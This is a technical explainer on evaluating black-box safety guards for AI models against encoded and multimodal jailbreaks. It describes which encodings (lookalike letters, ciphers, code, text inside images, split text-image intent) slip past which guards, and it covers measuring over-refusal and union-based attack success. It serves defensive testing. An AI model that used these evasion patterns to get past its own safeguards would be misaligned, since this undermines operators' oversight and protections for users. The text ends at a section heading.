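# Testing and tuning black-box guards against encoded and multimodal jailbreaks

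## What a black-box guard sees and how its errors are counted

A guard is a separate classifier that a company places before or after an AI model to screen requests and responses and block those it classifies as unsafe. The target model is the model that answers the requests the guard lets through. Many target models are now vision-language models, which take both images and text as input.

People attack such systems with jailbreaks, requests designed to make the target model answer when its training should have led it to refuse. In an encoded jailbreak, the attacker puts the harmful question into another notation, another language or a picture, and safety measures that would stop the plain version fail to detect it.

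Many operators use their guard as a black box. They send it inputs and get verdicts back, but they cannot examine its weights or internal activations to find out why it missed something. They can vary the inputs and count the resulting verdicts.

### From request to answer

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a guard for requests that combine text and images, and *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the order of its checks. The service first evaluates the input against every policy the operator has configured, running the policies in parallel to save time. If any policy fires, the user gets a fixed message and the service discards the target model's run. If none fires, the service also evaluates the target model's response, which it can return unchanged, replace with the fixed message, or return with sensitive details masked. AWS updates the models inside the guard automatically,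 so an error rate measured before an update may no longer hold afterward.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of jailbreak guards, sorts guards by whether they intervene before the target model, during its computation, or after it. Guards that work during the computation can use the target's internal features, so they are unavailable to anyone who can only access the target through an API. The survey also sorts guards by mechanism into fixed rules, statistical classifiers, and language models. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences for vision-language models, similarly separates off-model defences, which filter inputs or outputs, from on-model defences, which change the target or its computation. Off-model defences are easy to move from one target to another, but they add some delay.

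Wang and colleagues note that an attack works only if the guard allows the exchange and the target still produces harmful content. An output guard adds another obstacle by screening the answer, where it may catch harm that no check on the request could find.

### The view that reaches the guard

The guard works on a view, the version of the request that it receives, and never on the request as the user composed it. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of encoded jailbreaks on this notion.

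A text-only guard computes its score from a string of characters. Suppose two users send the same text, but one attaches a photograph of a cat and the other attaches a photograph of a written request for help with a crime. The guard gives both requests the same score, so any threshold will either block both or pass both.

Zhang and colleagues measured this with four text-only guards. They put harmful requests into images, left a harmless placeholder in the text field, and found that the guards blocked 0% of them. They also saw the same effect by accident, when one batch of harmless test images still had the request in the text field. A text-only guard blocked 74% of that batch, but none of it once the researchers removed the text. Their preprint, *Blind, Not Weak*, is one of four closely related 2026 preprints from an overlapping group of authors, and it covers only two open target models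 of 7 to 8 billion parameters. These limits affect the study's other percentages but hardly affect the 0%, which follows from what a text-only guard takes as input.

Product documentation from two vendors also shows that a firm can buy a multimodal guard and end up running a text-only one, or one with no image category for the requests it worries about. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service that can screen images and the text inside them. But when an operator connects it to Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google Cloud does not support screening of prompts that contain documents or images. In the separate Gemini Enterprise integration, the service screens documents but skips images embedded in them. On Amazon's service, according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, text screening is on by default, but the operator has to switch on image screening.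 The image filter covers misconduct, which includes requests for help with crime, in four regions. In the preview regions it covers only hate, insults, sexual content and violence.

A guard that receives the pixels may still classify them poorly. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper that introduces a competing guard, tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision on images alone. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.83 on pornography, 0.19 on violence and 0.0025 on weapons. The comparison is a little unfair, since Meta built the guard to screen images together with a conversation. Still, the scores vary enough that a guard's ability to handle one kind of harmful image shouldn't be taken as evidence that it can handle others.

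Image guards are particularly weak at handling words inside pictures. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), Google's paper on an image guard with 4 billion parameters, excludes from the guard's scope harmless pictures that overlaid text makes harmful, as well as conversations that interleave text and images. *KidsNanny* (2026), which describes a moderation system for children's content, states more broadly that purely visual classifiers cannot detect a threat carried by text in the image. These classifiers receive the letters as pixels but cannot read them.

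### What each family of encoding hides

Encodings differ in how much of the request they keep from the guard.

| Family | What the attacker changes | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic notation | Sentences become set theory or formal logic | The ordinary words for the harmful act |
| Rare or classical languages | The language | Wording that resembles the guard's training examples |
| Character ciphers | Every character, by a fixed rule | All recognisable words |
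| Code | The request becomes part of a programming task | The purpose, under the look of routine programming |
| Text in images | The medium | The whole request, if the guard takes only text |
| Content spread across an image | The layout, with pieces among distractions | The whole request from a text-only guard; from others, how the pieces connect |

A text-only guard also does not receive speech. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a guard for text, images, video and audio. Jia and colleagues add a case that spans the table's categories, in which the attacker splits the intent between the text field and the picture so that each half may look innocent. A guard that screens the halves separately can judge each one correctly and still miss the attack.

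When a request is written in symbolic notation, a rare language, a cipher or code, the guard receives every character but may not recover the meaning. Zhang and colleagues isolated this problem for code by keeping the harmful requests the same and changing only their form. The guards they tested blocked 97.4% of the requests in plain text and 43.4% in code form, with a clear drop for four of the five guards.

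The fifth guard, Meta's Llama Guard 3, blocked 94% of harmful requests in both plain and code form, but it also blocked 10% of harmless requests in plain form and 61% in code form. Some of its apparent skill was therefore a reaction to the format. A tester who sends only attacks would miss this. One remedy is to measure the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched benign requests in the same format.

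Evidence from outside this group supports the point about rare languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), a paper on a compact multilingual guard, reviews benchmarks in which safety training centred on English often fails on translated prompts and on languages with little training data. Guards such as PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard use multilingual training to address this, but according to the same review they remain primarily text-only, so their language coverage does not extend to the other rows of the table.

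### Mismatched generalisation

The usual explanation for these failures comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why safety-trained models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 still answered harmful requests. One was a conflict between a model's objectives, for instance between following instructions and refusing. The paper called the other mismatched generalisation.

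A language model first learns from a large and varied body of text, and developers then train it to refuse harmful requests using a far smaller and narrower set of examples. The model therefore picks up abilities, such as reading a common computer encoding, that the refusal examples never cover. When a harmful request is written in that encoding, the model can still read it, but its refusal training does not carry over. Wei and colleagues tested this idea by designing new attacks from their two principles, and the attacks worked on over 96% of the prompts they evaluated. However, they inferred the gap in the training data from the models' behaviour, and they hedged the claim with "likely" and "plausible".

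Those models are no longer sold, so the 96% figure doesn't describe any current product, but more recent papers support the mechanism. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) found that safety failed to carry over to inputs with the same meaning in another form, including translated and multi-image inputs. *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (Long, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as still often failing outside the linguistic formats it covered.

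All three studies concern the target model's own training. Adding a guard creates a second possible mismatch, between what the guard recognises and what the target can decode. An encoding is useful to an attacker only if the target understands it and the guard does not. Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. Guards are often small (ShieldGemma 2 has 4 billion parameters and Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion), so a large target may well be able to read notations that its guard cannot. Using a larger guard would probably not be enough to fix this. Wei and colleagues expected the mismatch to get worse in larger models unless safety training widened too, and a large guard with narrow training could have the same problem.

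### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester sends a system 200 harmful requests, all in one encoding, and 1,000 benign ones. These counts are invented.

| Requests | Sent | Guard blocks | Guard passes, target refuses | Guard passes, harmless answer | Guard passes, harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 150 | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Benign | 1,000 | 80 | 60 | 860 | 0 |

The guard's decision has four possible outcomes. It blocks a harmful request (150 true positives) or lets one through (50 false negatives, or misses). It blocks a benign request (80 false positives) or lets one through (920 true negatives).

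The block rate is the share of requests the guard stops. It should be reported separately for harmful requests, here 75%, and benign ones, here 8%. Wang and colleagues report the same information as a pass guardrail rate, here 25%, and a false positive rate, here 8%. A single combined figure would depend on the mix of harmful and benign traffic. In the table, 150 of the 230 blocks are correct. If the same guard, with the same two block rates, received a million requests of which 1,000 were harmful, it would make 750 correct blocks and 79,920 wrong ones, so fewer than one block in a hundred would be correct.

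The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer from the whole system. Here the guard passes 50 of 200 requests (25%) and the target answers 18 of those 50 harmfully (36%), so the rate is 25% × 36% = 9%. A tester can't get the 36% by running the target without its guard, because the 50 requests that passed are not a random sample of the 200. The 9% is also for a single encoding. If an attacker can try several, the relevant figure is best-of-suite attack success, the share of harmful behaviours that at least one attack in a fixed set elicits.

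The 12 harmless answers are worth examining separately. Wei and colleagues used a separate label, "unclear", for answers where the model misunderstood the request or went off topic. If many of the 12 fit that label, the attack success rate may be low only because the target could not decode the notation. A more capable target might then give harmful answers to the same prompts, even with the same guard.

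Over-refusal is the share of benign requests refused by either the guard or the target. In the table, that is (80 + 60) / 1,000, or 14%.

A guard that blocks all 1,200 requests brings the attack success rate to zero and blocks every harmful request, but its over-refusal rate is 100%. No one would deploy it, though real classifiers err in the same direction. *ShieldGemma 2* includes a test on about 500 images, 32% of which broke Google's policy on violence. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o mini, used as a baseline, flagged every violating image, but only 40.2% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that it flagged about 70% of the acceptable images. ShieldGemma 2 itself caught 90.4% of the violations and, by the same arithmetic, flagged about 10% of the acceptable images. Google wrote both the test and the policy, so the ranking means little, but a table showing only the share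 of violations caught would have put GPT-4o mini first.

### Guard blocks and model refusals

A user who gets "I can't help with that" rarely knows which component produced it. The operator should know, because the remedies differ, and some services identify the source. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier on one of its current Claude models declines a request, the response has its own stop reason and usually a policy category, such as cyber or biological harm. The classifier may decline before any output or partway through, and benign cybersecurity work can trigger it. The refusal technically counts as a successful response, so monitoring for server errors will miss it. Anthropic advises operators to log refusals separately.

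An operator can also have a declined request retried on another model. A benign request may then count as blocked and still get an answer, so a test of the guard has to record the block and the answer separately.

Blocks are easy to count when the guard returns a fixed message. Identifying harmful answers, or refusals in the target's own words, requires a judge, which is a person or model that labels responses. Zhang and colleagues used a small OpenAI model as the judge and compared its labels with human ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.79 for refusals and 0.68 for harm. The judge's errors affect attack success rates but not block rates counted from a fixed message.

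The target model can account for much of the refusal of benign requests. Zhang and colleagues sent two unguarded target models benign requests from OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused or hedged on 25.8% of them and InternVL3-8B on 59.8%. With the guard WildGuard in front, the totals rose to 48.2% and 74.8%. With Llama Guard 3 in front of InternVL3-8B, the total was 59.3%, about the same as with no guard, so switching to a gentler guard would barely reduce it. Ordinary traffic would give lower rates than this benchmark, and results from two small open models are weak evidence about large commercial ones. But the target's share is easy to measure on any system that can run once with its guard off.

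The guard and the target can also refuse the same requests. Suppose the target in the invented table, running alone, would refuse 90 of the 1,000 benign requests. The guard blocks 80 requests, including 30 of those 90, which leaves 60 for the target to refuse. Adding the guard therefore raises over-refusal from 9% to 14%, an increase of 5 points, although the guard blocks 8% of benign requests.

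## Choosing the harmful and benign test requests

Testing a guard requires harmful requests to find what it misses and benign requests to find what it blocks by mistake. For encoded jailbreaks, the tester first chooses which harmful behaviours to ask for, then which formats to put them in, then which benign requests to compare them with, and finally whether to put those benign requests into the same formats. Published tests of encoded attacks rarely address the last choice.

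### Harmful behaviours

A harmful behaviour is one specific thing the target model should not help with, such as writing a defamatory article. Testers usually take behaviours from a public benchmark, so that results for different guards come from the same requests.

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, combines a set of harmful behaviours with a classifier that labels responses as harmful or not. It measures how often attacks get harmful answers and how reliably models refuse. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang and colleagues used 100 of these behaviours while designing their study, then repeated the whole experiment on the next 100, which had not influenced the design. They found no significant difference between the two sets after correcting for the number of comparisons. Anyone who plans to adjust a guard should hold back a second set like this, because adjustments may work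 only on the requests used to make them.

JailbreakBench (Chao et al., 2024) pairs each of its 100 harmful behaviours with a benign request on the same theme, so it can measure refusals of both harmful and benign requests.

OmniSafeBench-MM covers 50 categories of harm in 9 risk domains, whereas the earlier multimodal benchmarks that Jia and colleagues compared it with had between 5 and 16 categories. The phrasing also varies, so that some requests ask for advice, some give an order and some make a statement. A language model wrote the texts, and an image generator drew a picture from keywords in each one. The benchmark comes with 13 attacks and 15 defences. It scores each answer on harm, fit to the request and level of detail, and counts a jailbreak as successful only if all three scores are at least 3. All the generated requests are risky, so a tester has to get benign ones elsewhere.

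Having many categories helps only if the sample covers them. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guards on prompts sampled from a much larger collection. They sorted the unsafe prompts by nine risk categories and two languages, then drew 1% from each of the 18 groups. A random 1% of the whole collection could have missed a small category.

### Formats

The same behaviours should go into every format, so that a difference in block rates can only come from the format. It makes sense to include at least one encoding from each family the target model can read.

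The operator first needs to check whether the target model can read each encoding. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried seven encodings on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the encodings were unreadable to all four models, which refused nearly everything written in them, harmful or not. Those refusals don't show whether a model recognises harm. To find such cases, the researchers asked each model to decode the text and restate it. The operator has to repeat this check after changing the target.

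Published attacks also almost always put encoded text inside a wrapper, a fixed passage in ordinary words that introduces the encoding and asks the model to work with it. A tester who compares plain requests with wrapped, encoded ones is therefore changing both the characters and the surrounding words.

*TRACE*, by a separate group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, confirms that the test should include encoded prompts. Of the ten attack strategies Wu and colleagues included, encoding reduced the guards' performance most. PolyGuard-8B's F1 score for judging target models' final answers was 84% across the whole benchmark, but 30% when the prompt was encoded.

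However, only the unsafe prompts in Wu and colleagues' collection used attack strategies. The safe prompts were plain text from ordinary conversations with chatbots. PolyGuard-8B wrongly flagged 9% of these safe prompts. That figure is useful for ordinary conversation, but it doesn't measure how often the guard would flag a harmless prompt written in a cipher.

### Matched benign requests

Benign requests differ in how closely they resemble harmful ones. If a tester compares harmful requests about weapons with benign requests about cooking, a guard that flags the word "weapon" will look perfect. Theme-matched pairs, like those in JailbreakBench, make keyword matching less useful.

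Two text benchmarks use benign requests that look harmful. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) measures how often models refuse clearly safe prompts because their wording resembles that of unsafe ones. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2025) measures over-refusal on harmless prompts that seem toxic. Its harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard, spans ten categories.

A test's result can depend on whether its benign requests are easy or hard. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) measured how much attaching a blank image to text requests increased models' refusals. The image did not increase refusals of neutral instructions, but it considerably increased refusals of OR-Bench's toxic-looking requests. Testing only the neutral instructions would have missed this effect.

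The choice of test requests can also change which guard looks best. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared their guard with 12 others. On XSTest, which they used with both safe and unsafe prompts, WildGuard had the highest F1 score, 95%, and Llama Guard 3 had 88%. On PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with unsafe-looking cues, such as a question about killing a mosquito, WildGuard wrongly blocked about 23% and Llama Guard 3 about 5%. The largest version of ShieldGemma had the lowest rate, 2%, but its average F1 across six mixed benchmarks was only 36%, which suggests that it flagged too few prompts of any kind.

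XSTest and OR-Bench contain only text. *MOSSBench* (Multimodal Oversensitivity Benchmark, 2024) adds images. It contains safe requests with images that a model may mistake for harmful ones, along with a contrasting set of harmful requests, so a tester can compare refusal rates on the two. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results by image subject, including people, children and text for the model to read. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, refused 40.3% of the benign requests when the researchers added a safety instruction to its system prompt.

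*DUAL-Bench* (2025) is closer to the encoded attacks that put text in images. Each test uses the same neutral prompt, which asks the model to describe an image containing a written instruction. Some instructions are harmful and others are entirely safe, such as one for making a cake. This shows whether a model responds to the text in the image. But a cake recipe looks nothing like a harmful request, so a model could pass by recognising the topic alone. Rendering JailbreakBench's benign requests as images would make a harder test.

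### Benign requests in the attack's format

A false positive rate measured on plain text can be far too low for encoded text. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a Llama Guard model rejected only 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, and Lek and colleagues also found a low false positive rate for Llama Guard 3 on PHTest. But in *Blind, Not Weak*, Llama Guard 3 blocked 61% of harmless requests in code form.

Llama Guard 3's harm gap fell from 84 points in plain text to 33 in code form, although the guard blocked harmful requests equally often in both.

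Researchers seldom measure how often benign requests in an attack's format are refused or flagged. For *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the input, together with the XSTest and OR-Bench papers, and only one of the thirteen reported this rate. In that paper, Handa and colleagues (2025) reworded 50 harmful requests to make them safe while keeping the alarming vocabulary, then encoded them with five ciphers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrongly treated up to 40% of them as unsafe. Wei and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023, sending a harmless control prompt with each attack, but they used a single prompt and were checking whether the model could still answer correctly.

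*Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a September 2026 preprint, fills this gap with a paired experiment. It has the same lead author as *Blind, Not Weak* and belongs to the same overlapping group of preprints. It tests target models without a guard, so its refusal figures don't transfer to guards. The same test design works for guards, though, because a guard also accepts or rejects each request.

The researchers sent all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and their 100 benign counterparts to four models in plain text, and again inside the usual wrapper with some letters replaced by lookalikes from another alphabet. The altered text looks almost unchanged to a person, but the model receives different characters. A small OpenAI model judged whether each response was a refusal. The table gives refusal rates as fractions, so 0.92 means the model refused 92 of 100 requests.

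| Model | Harmful refusal: plain | Harmful refusal: encoded | Benign refusal: plain | Benign refusal: encoded | Harm gap: plain | Harm gap: encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

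With encoded text, the four models' refusal rates on harmful requests differ by at most 0.08. Four identical models would typically differ by about 0.04 through chance, so this comparison is nearly useless for ranking them. Their refusal rates on benign requests differ by up to 0.69.

Llama's refusal of harmful requests rose slightly under the encoding, which would look like a good result in a test without benign requests. But it also refused 99 of the 100 benign requests, and its harm gap fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Qwen scored almost the same on harmful requests but still accepted 70 of the benign ones.

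Mistral refused 38 of the 100 harmful requests in plain text and 91 when they were encoded, but its refusals of benign requests also rose, from 1 to 63. A test with only harmful requests would have misleadingly suggested a large gain in safety. Mistral's harm gap fell by 0.09, too small a change to distinguish from zero with this many prompts. The fall was statistically clear for the other three models.

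The harm gap should be reported with the two refusal rates behind it, because a system that refuses nothing and one that refuses everything both have a gap of zero. In plain text, Mistral's gap of 0.37 came from refusing few requests of either kind, while Tülu's encoded gap of 0.45 came from refusing many of both. Encoded rates should also be compared with plain-text rates, since refusing 99% of encoded benign requests would be unremarkable for a model that already refused 95% of the plain ones.

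A test that uses only harmful requests can also miss an improvement. Tülu's developers released a version of the model after each stage of its later training, and Zhang and colleagues tested the earliest and latest of these on the same encoded requests. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 0.99 to 0.94, a difference of five prompts that could be chance, while refusal of benign requests fell from 0.79 to 0.48. The harm gap therefore rose from 0.20 to 0.46, but the harmful requests alone would have shown either no change or a slight decline. The gap in plain text rose by about the same amount, so training did not bring the encoded gap closer to the plain one.

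*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes training a compact guard through six additions to the training data and one change of training objective. Repeatedly, a change that helped the guard catch more disguised harmful requests also made it block more disguised benign ones, or a change that reduced the blocking of benign requests let more harmful ones through. The developers could see this trade-off only because they tested both kinds of request.

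### The wrapper-only arm

Zhang and colleagues added a third condition to find out whether the models were reacting to the altered letters or to the words around them. They put each request inside the attack's wrapper without encoding it, but kept the wrapper's statement that the request was encoded.

If the harm gap is smaller in this arm than in the plain arm, the wrapper caused the drop. Any further drop in the encoded arm comes from the characters. The researchers reran all three arms for this comparison, so some figures differ slightly from those above.

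| Model | Benign refusal: plain | Benign refusal: wrapper only | Benign refusal: encoded | Harm gap: plain | Harm gap: wrapper only | Harm gap: encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

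The wrapper alone accounts for 0.67 of the 0.84 drop in Llama's gap. Llama refused 83 of 100 harmless requests that it could read, because of the words around them. Tülu also lost most of its gap to the wrapper. Qwen was almost unaffected by the wrapper and lost 0.25 to the altered letters. Mistral's gap rose with the wrapper, possibly by chance, and then fell when the letters were altered.

These causes need different fixes. A preprocessor that restores normal letters but leaves the wrapper in place would probably do little for benign users of Llama, but it might help those of Qwen. A tester who compared only plain and encoded requests would have blamed the encoding in both cases.

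The same control works on a guard. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) reports a guard that blocked 25 of 100 encoded harmful requests. It also blocked 44 of 100 benign plain requests in the same wrapper, and 45 of 100 with no wrapper. Because the guard blocked harmless text more often than the attack, its 25 blocks are not evidence that it decoded the requests and recognised the harm. The paper accepts a block rate on encoded attacks as meaningful only if it exceeds the guard's block rate on benign plain text in the same wrapper.

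For image attacks, a blank image can serve as the wrapper. The tester sends the request as ordinary text and attaches the blank image, as in *The Uncontrolled Variable*. If the blank image alone makes the guard or target refuse more often, some of the refusals in the image arm are reactions to the attachment.

The extra arms add few requests. With 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, the plain, wrapper-only and encoded arms total 600 requests. A further encoding with its own wrapper adds 400, because it can reuse the plain arm.

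### A second encoding

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with letters from a mathematical alphabet that look like bold type. Llama, Qwen and Tülu could read these letters. Mistral could not, and it refused every request, harmful or benign, so its result can't be used to compare the two.

The results were quite different from those with lookalike letters. Llama refused 59 of the 100 harmful requests and 41 of the benign ones, so its harm gap was 0.18, up from 0.00. Qwen's gap of 0.77 was its largest under any encoding, and it refused only 9 benign requests. Tülu refused 44 harmful requests and 6 benign ones, a gap of 0.38.

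This weakens any general claim that encoding destroys the ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones. It also limits the finding that models look alike on harmful requests, because the three models that could read the bold letters refused those requests at rates from 0.44 to 0.86, far enough apart to compare. Ranking models by these rates still gives a different order from ranking them by the harm gap, since Llama refused more harmful requests than Tülu but Tülu separated harmful from benign better. With 100 prompts per cell, both differences are close to the smallest the experiment can detect.

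Only these two of the seven encodings gave usable results on more than one model. No model could read two of the others, and the researchers excluded the remaining three because the models often repeated the encoded text back, which the judge counted as a refusal. They also found that this exclusion rule removes encodings with large harm gaps somewhat more often than others, so the remaining results may make encoding look more damaging than it is. A tester should measure each format separately rather than average the results into one figure for "encoded text".

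### Legitimate users of unusual formats

One objection is that refusing odd formats may be the right behaviour. Few legitimate users replace letters with lookalikes from another alphabet and tell the model they have done so. If nearly everyone who sends such a request is an attacker, refusing them all affects few legitimate users, and a harm gap of zero is not a problem.

Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether blanket refusal is desirable. They argue that, either way, a test with only harmful requests can't distinguish it from selective refusal. Llama scores 0.99 and Qwen 0.91 on such a test, but those scores don't show that one model refuses almost everything in the format while the other accepts most benign requests.

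The bold-letter results are another reason the difference matters. Llama refused 99% of harmful requests written in lookalike letters but only 59% of those in bold letters. A tester who took the 99% as proof that Llama recognises harm in disguised letters would have wrongly expected similar results with bold ones. If an operator does want to ban a format outright, a simple rule that checks which characters a request contains could often do so more predictably than a guard.

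The objection is also much weaker for other formats. Programmers paste encoded strings from configuration files and error logs to find out what they contain. Security analysts ask what a piece of obscure code does. Students write questions in set theory and formal logic, classicists work with Latin, and puzzle fans send ciphers. Some people decorate social media posts with bold mathematical letters. Text in images is even more common, since users send screenshots of error messages, photographs of letters and worksheets, menus, receipts and signs. A guard that blocked all such images would make a vision-language model useless for much of what people use it for.

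An operator may reasonably set a different limit for each format on the share of benign requests the guard blocks, depending on who uses that format. Setting these limits requires measuring the share separately for each format, which can only be done with benign test requests in that format.

### Faults in benign samples

A test that includes benign requests can still have faults, some of them easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues found two in their own work on *Blind, Not Weak*.

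OR-Bench-Hard lists its prompts by category, so the first 100, which the researchers initially used, covered only two of the ten categories. A guard could have blocked almost everything in the other eight without affecting the result. The researchers then drew 30 prompts from each category and reran the benign tests. The share of benign requests that InternVL3-8B refused with no guard rose from 53% to 59.8%, while for Qwen2.5-VL-7B it stayed at about 26%. The main comparisons kept their direction.

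The repair introduced the second fault. When the researchers made images from the new benign prompts, they also left each request in the text field, whereas the harmful images had only a harmless placeholder there. This caused the 74% block rate described earlier, which fell to 0% once they removed the text. A tester who missed the mistake would have found that a text-only guard blocked 0% of harmful images and 74% of benign ones, a harm gap of minus 74 points. That comparison would have been meaningless because the two sets had different kinds of text. The researchers now run an automatic check that the text field is correct in every condition. It also helps to save exactly what the guard receives for a few requests of each kind and compare them side by side.

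Another fault is using the guard's own verdicts to select the test requests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) discusses a study in which attackers slightly altered harmless images so that a guard would block them. The researchers started with images the guard already classified as safe and replaced any prompt that caused a false alarm. The guard then had a false positive rate of 0.0–0.4% on the unaltered images. This selection was sensible for studying the attack, but the low rate results from it and doesn't estimate how often the guard blocks harmless images.

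Harmful and benign sets can also differ in ways unrelated to harm. In JailbreakBench, the harmful requests average 86 characters and the benign ones 74, so a guard that reacted to length would show a harm gap without detecting any harm. Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets by length in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, and the gaps changed by at most 0.024.

The researchers had a harder time ruling out a difference in legibility between the harmful and benign requests. For most of the project, they had checked only whether the models could decode the harmful ones. If the benign ones were harder to read, the models might have refused them out of confusion, which would have explained the loss of the harm gap. After a reader raised this, the researchers tested both sets. In fifteen of sixteen combinations of model and encoding, the models decoded harmful and benign requests at rates within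 0.02 of each other. The exception was Tülu with lookalike letters, which decoded 88% of the harmful requests and 78% of the benign ones.

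## Scoring a guard against a whole set of attacks

A test with several attack formats produces an attack success rate for each one, and the tester has to judge the guard from those rates. According to *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang et al.), most evaluations of jailbreak defences report the average. But the average ignores that an attacker who fails with one format can try the next. Best-of-suite attack success accounts for this by counting a harmful behaviour if any attack in a fixed set elicits it.

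### The formula

An attack breaks a behaviour when the whole system gives a harmful answer. Let s(a, b) be 1 if attack a breaks behaviour b, and 0 if it doesn't. For each behaviour, m(b) is the largest of these values over all the attacks, so it is 1 if anything worked. With N behaviours, best-of-suite attack success is

S = [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(N)] / N, where m(b) = max over all attacks a of s(a, b).

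The same figure comes from listing the behaviours each attack breaks, merging the lists without duplicates, and dividing the length of the merged list by N. This is why the figure is also called the union.

Suppose a tester runs four attacks on ten behaviours, and each attack breaks two. The average success rate is 20%, regardless of which behaviours they break. If all four attacks break the same two behaviours, the union is also 20%, and an attacker who tries all four gets harmful answers for two behaviours. If no two attacks break the same behaviour, the union is 80%, and the attacker gets harmful answers for eight.

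The union cannot be lower than the best single attack's rate or higher than the sum of all the rates. Where it falls between those limits depends on how often the attacks succeed on the same behaviours. A tester has to keep the result for every pair of attack and behaviour, because the union cannot be calculated from each attack's total alone.

### AutoAttack

The method comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker makes tiny changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four such attacks into a package called AutoAttack and fixed all their settings, so that testers had nothing to tune. They scored each classifier by the worst case over the four attacks.

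They gave two reasons for using different kinds of attack. First, a particular attack may fail badly on some classifiers, but at least one of the four always worked well in their tests. Second, attacks with similar average success rates may succeed on different pictures, which makes the worst case more severe than any single attack would suggest.

AutoAttack is still in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it on 1,024 examples per model. The same paper summarises a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues advise testers to adapt their attacks to the defence, use a diverse set of attacks, and check that each one has run long enough to converge.

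Applying the method to jailbreaks changes it in two ways. First, a judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful, whereas a wrong label on a picture is easy to verify. Second, a suite of encoded jailbreaks usually sends every guard the same prepared requests, while AutoAttack, despite its fixed settings, searches for a new change to the picture against each classifier. The jailbreak suite is therefore probably further from what a determined attacker could do.

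### The gap between the average and the union

Zhang and colleagues ran eleven attacks, five in text and six in images, on 100 behaviours, using five guards and the two open target models of 7 to 8 billion parameters described earlier. With a guard in front of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the union was 3.9 to 4.7 times the average, depending on the guard. For WildGuard, the average was 19% and the union 77%.

The ratio was 3.3 with no guard and rose as high as 6.8 when the researchers added a guard and decoded each request into plain words before the guard screened it. Decoding made most of the attacks much weaker, which greatly lowered the average, but the attacks that still worked succeeded on different behaviours from one another.

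The ratio of the union to the average is a poor measure for comparing studies, because ineffective attacks inflate it. One of the eleven attacks, a character cipher that Qwen could not read, succeeded on at most 1% of behaviours. Leaving it out raises WildGuard's average from 19.4% to 21.2% and changes the union by at most one point, so the ratio drops from about 4.0 to 3.6. It is better to compare the union with the strongest single attack. Against WildGuard, that attack broke 45% of behaviours, so the other ten added 32 points. Across the five guards, the strongest attack alone accounted for 53% to 73% of the union.

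A defence can also block attacks without lowering the union. Zhang and colleagues tried a detector that looks for tampering in images. At one setting it blocked 9% of the attack requests, but the union stayed at 89%, the same as with no defence. Every request it blocked either would have failed anyway or asked for a behaviour that another attack still elicited. The researchers later found mistakes in their version of this detector, so the result is weak evidence about the published method, but the same thing could happen with any defence.

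The average and the union can move in opposite directions. The study's comparisons included SemanticSmooth, a published defence that paraphrases each request several times and takes a vote on the responses. When the researchers raised the number of paraphrases from five to ten, eight of the eleven attacks became weaker and the average fell from 23.5% to 22.0%, but the union rose from 81% to 83%.

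Doubling the paraphrases brought no detectable benefit against an attacker with all eleven formats. The extra paraphrases stopped the attacks on 4 behaviours and let them succeed on 6 others. Chance easily explains that difference, so the rise is not evidence that more paraphrases made the defence worse. The fall in the average is small too, but a tester who looked only at the average might have reported a modest improvement.

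### One attempt or many

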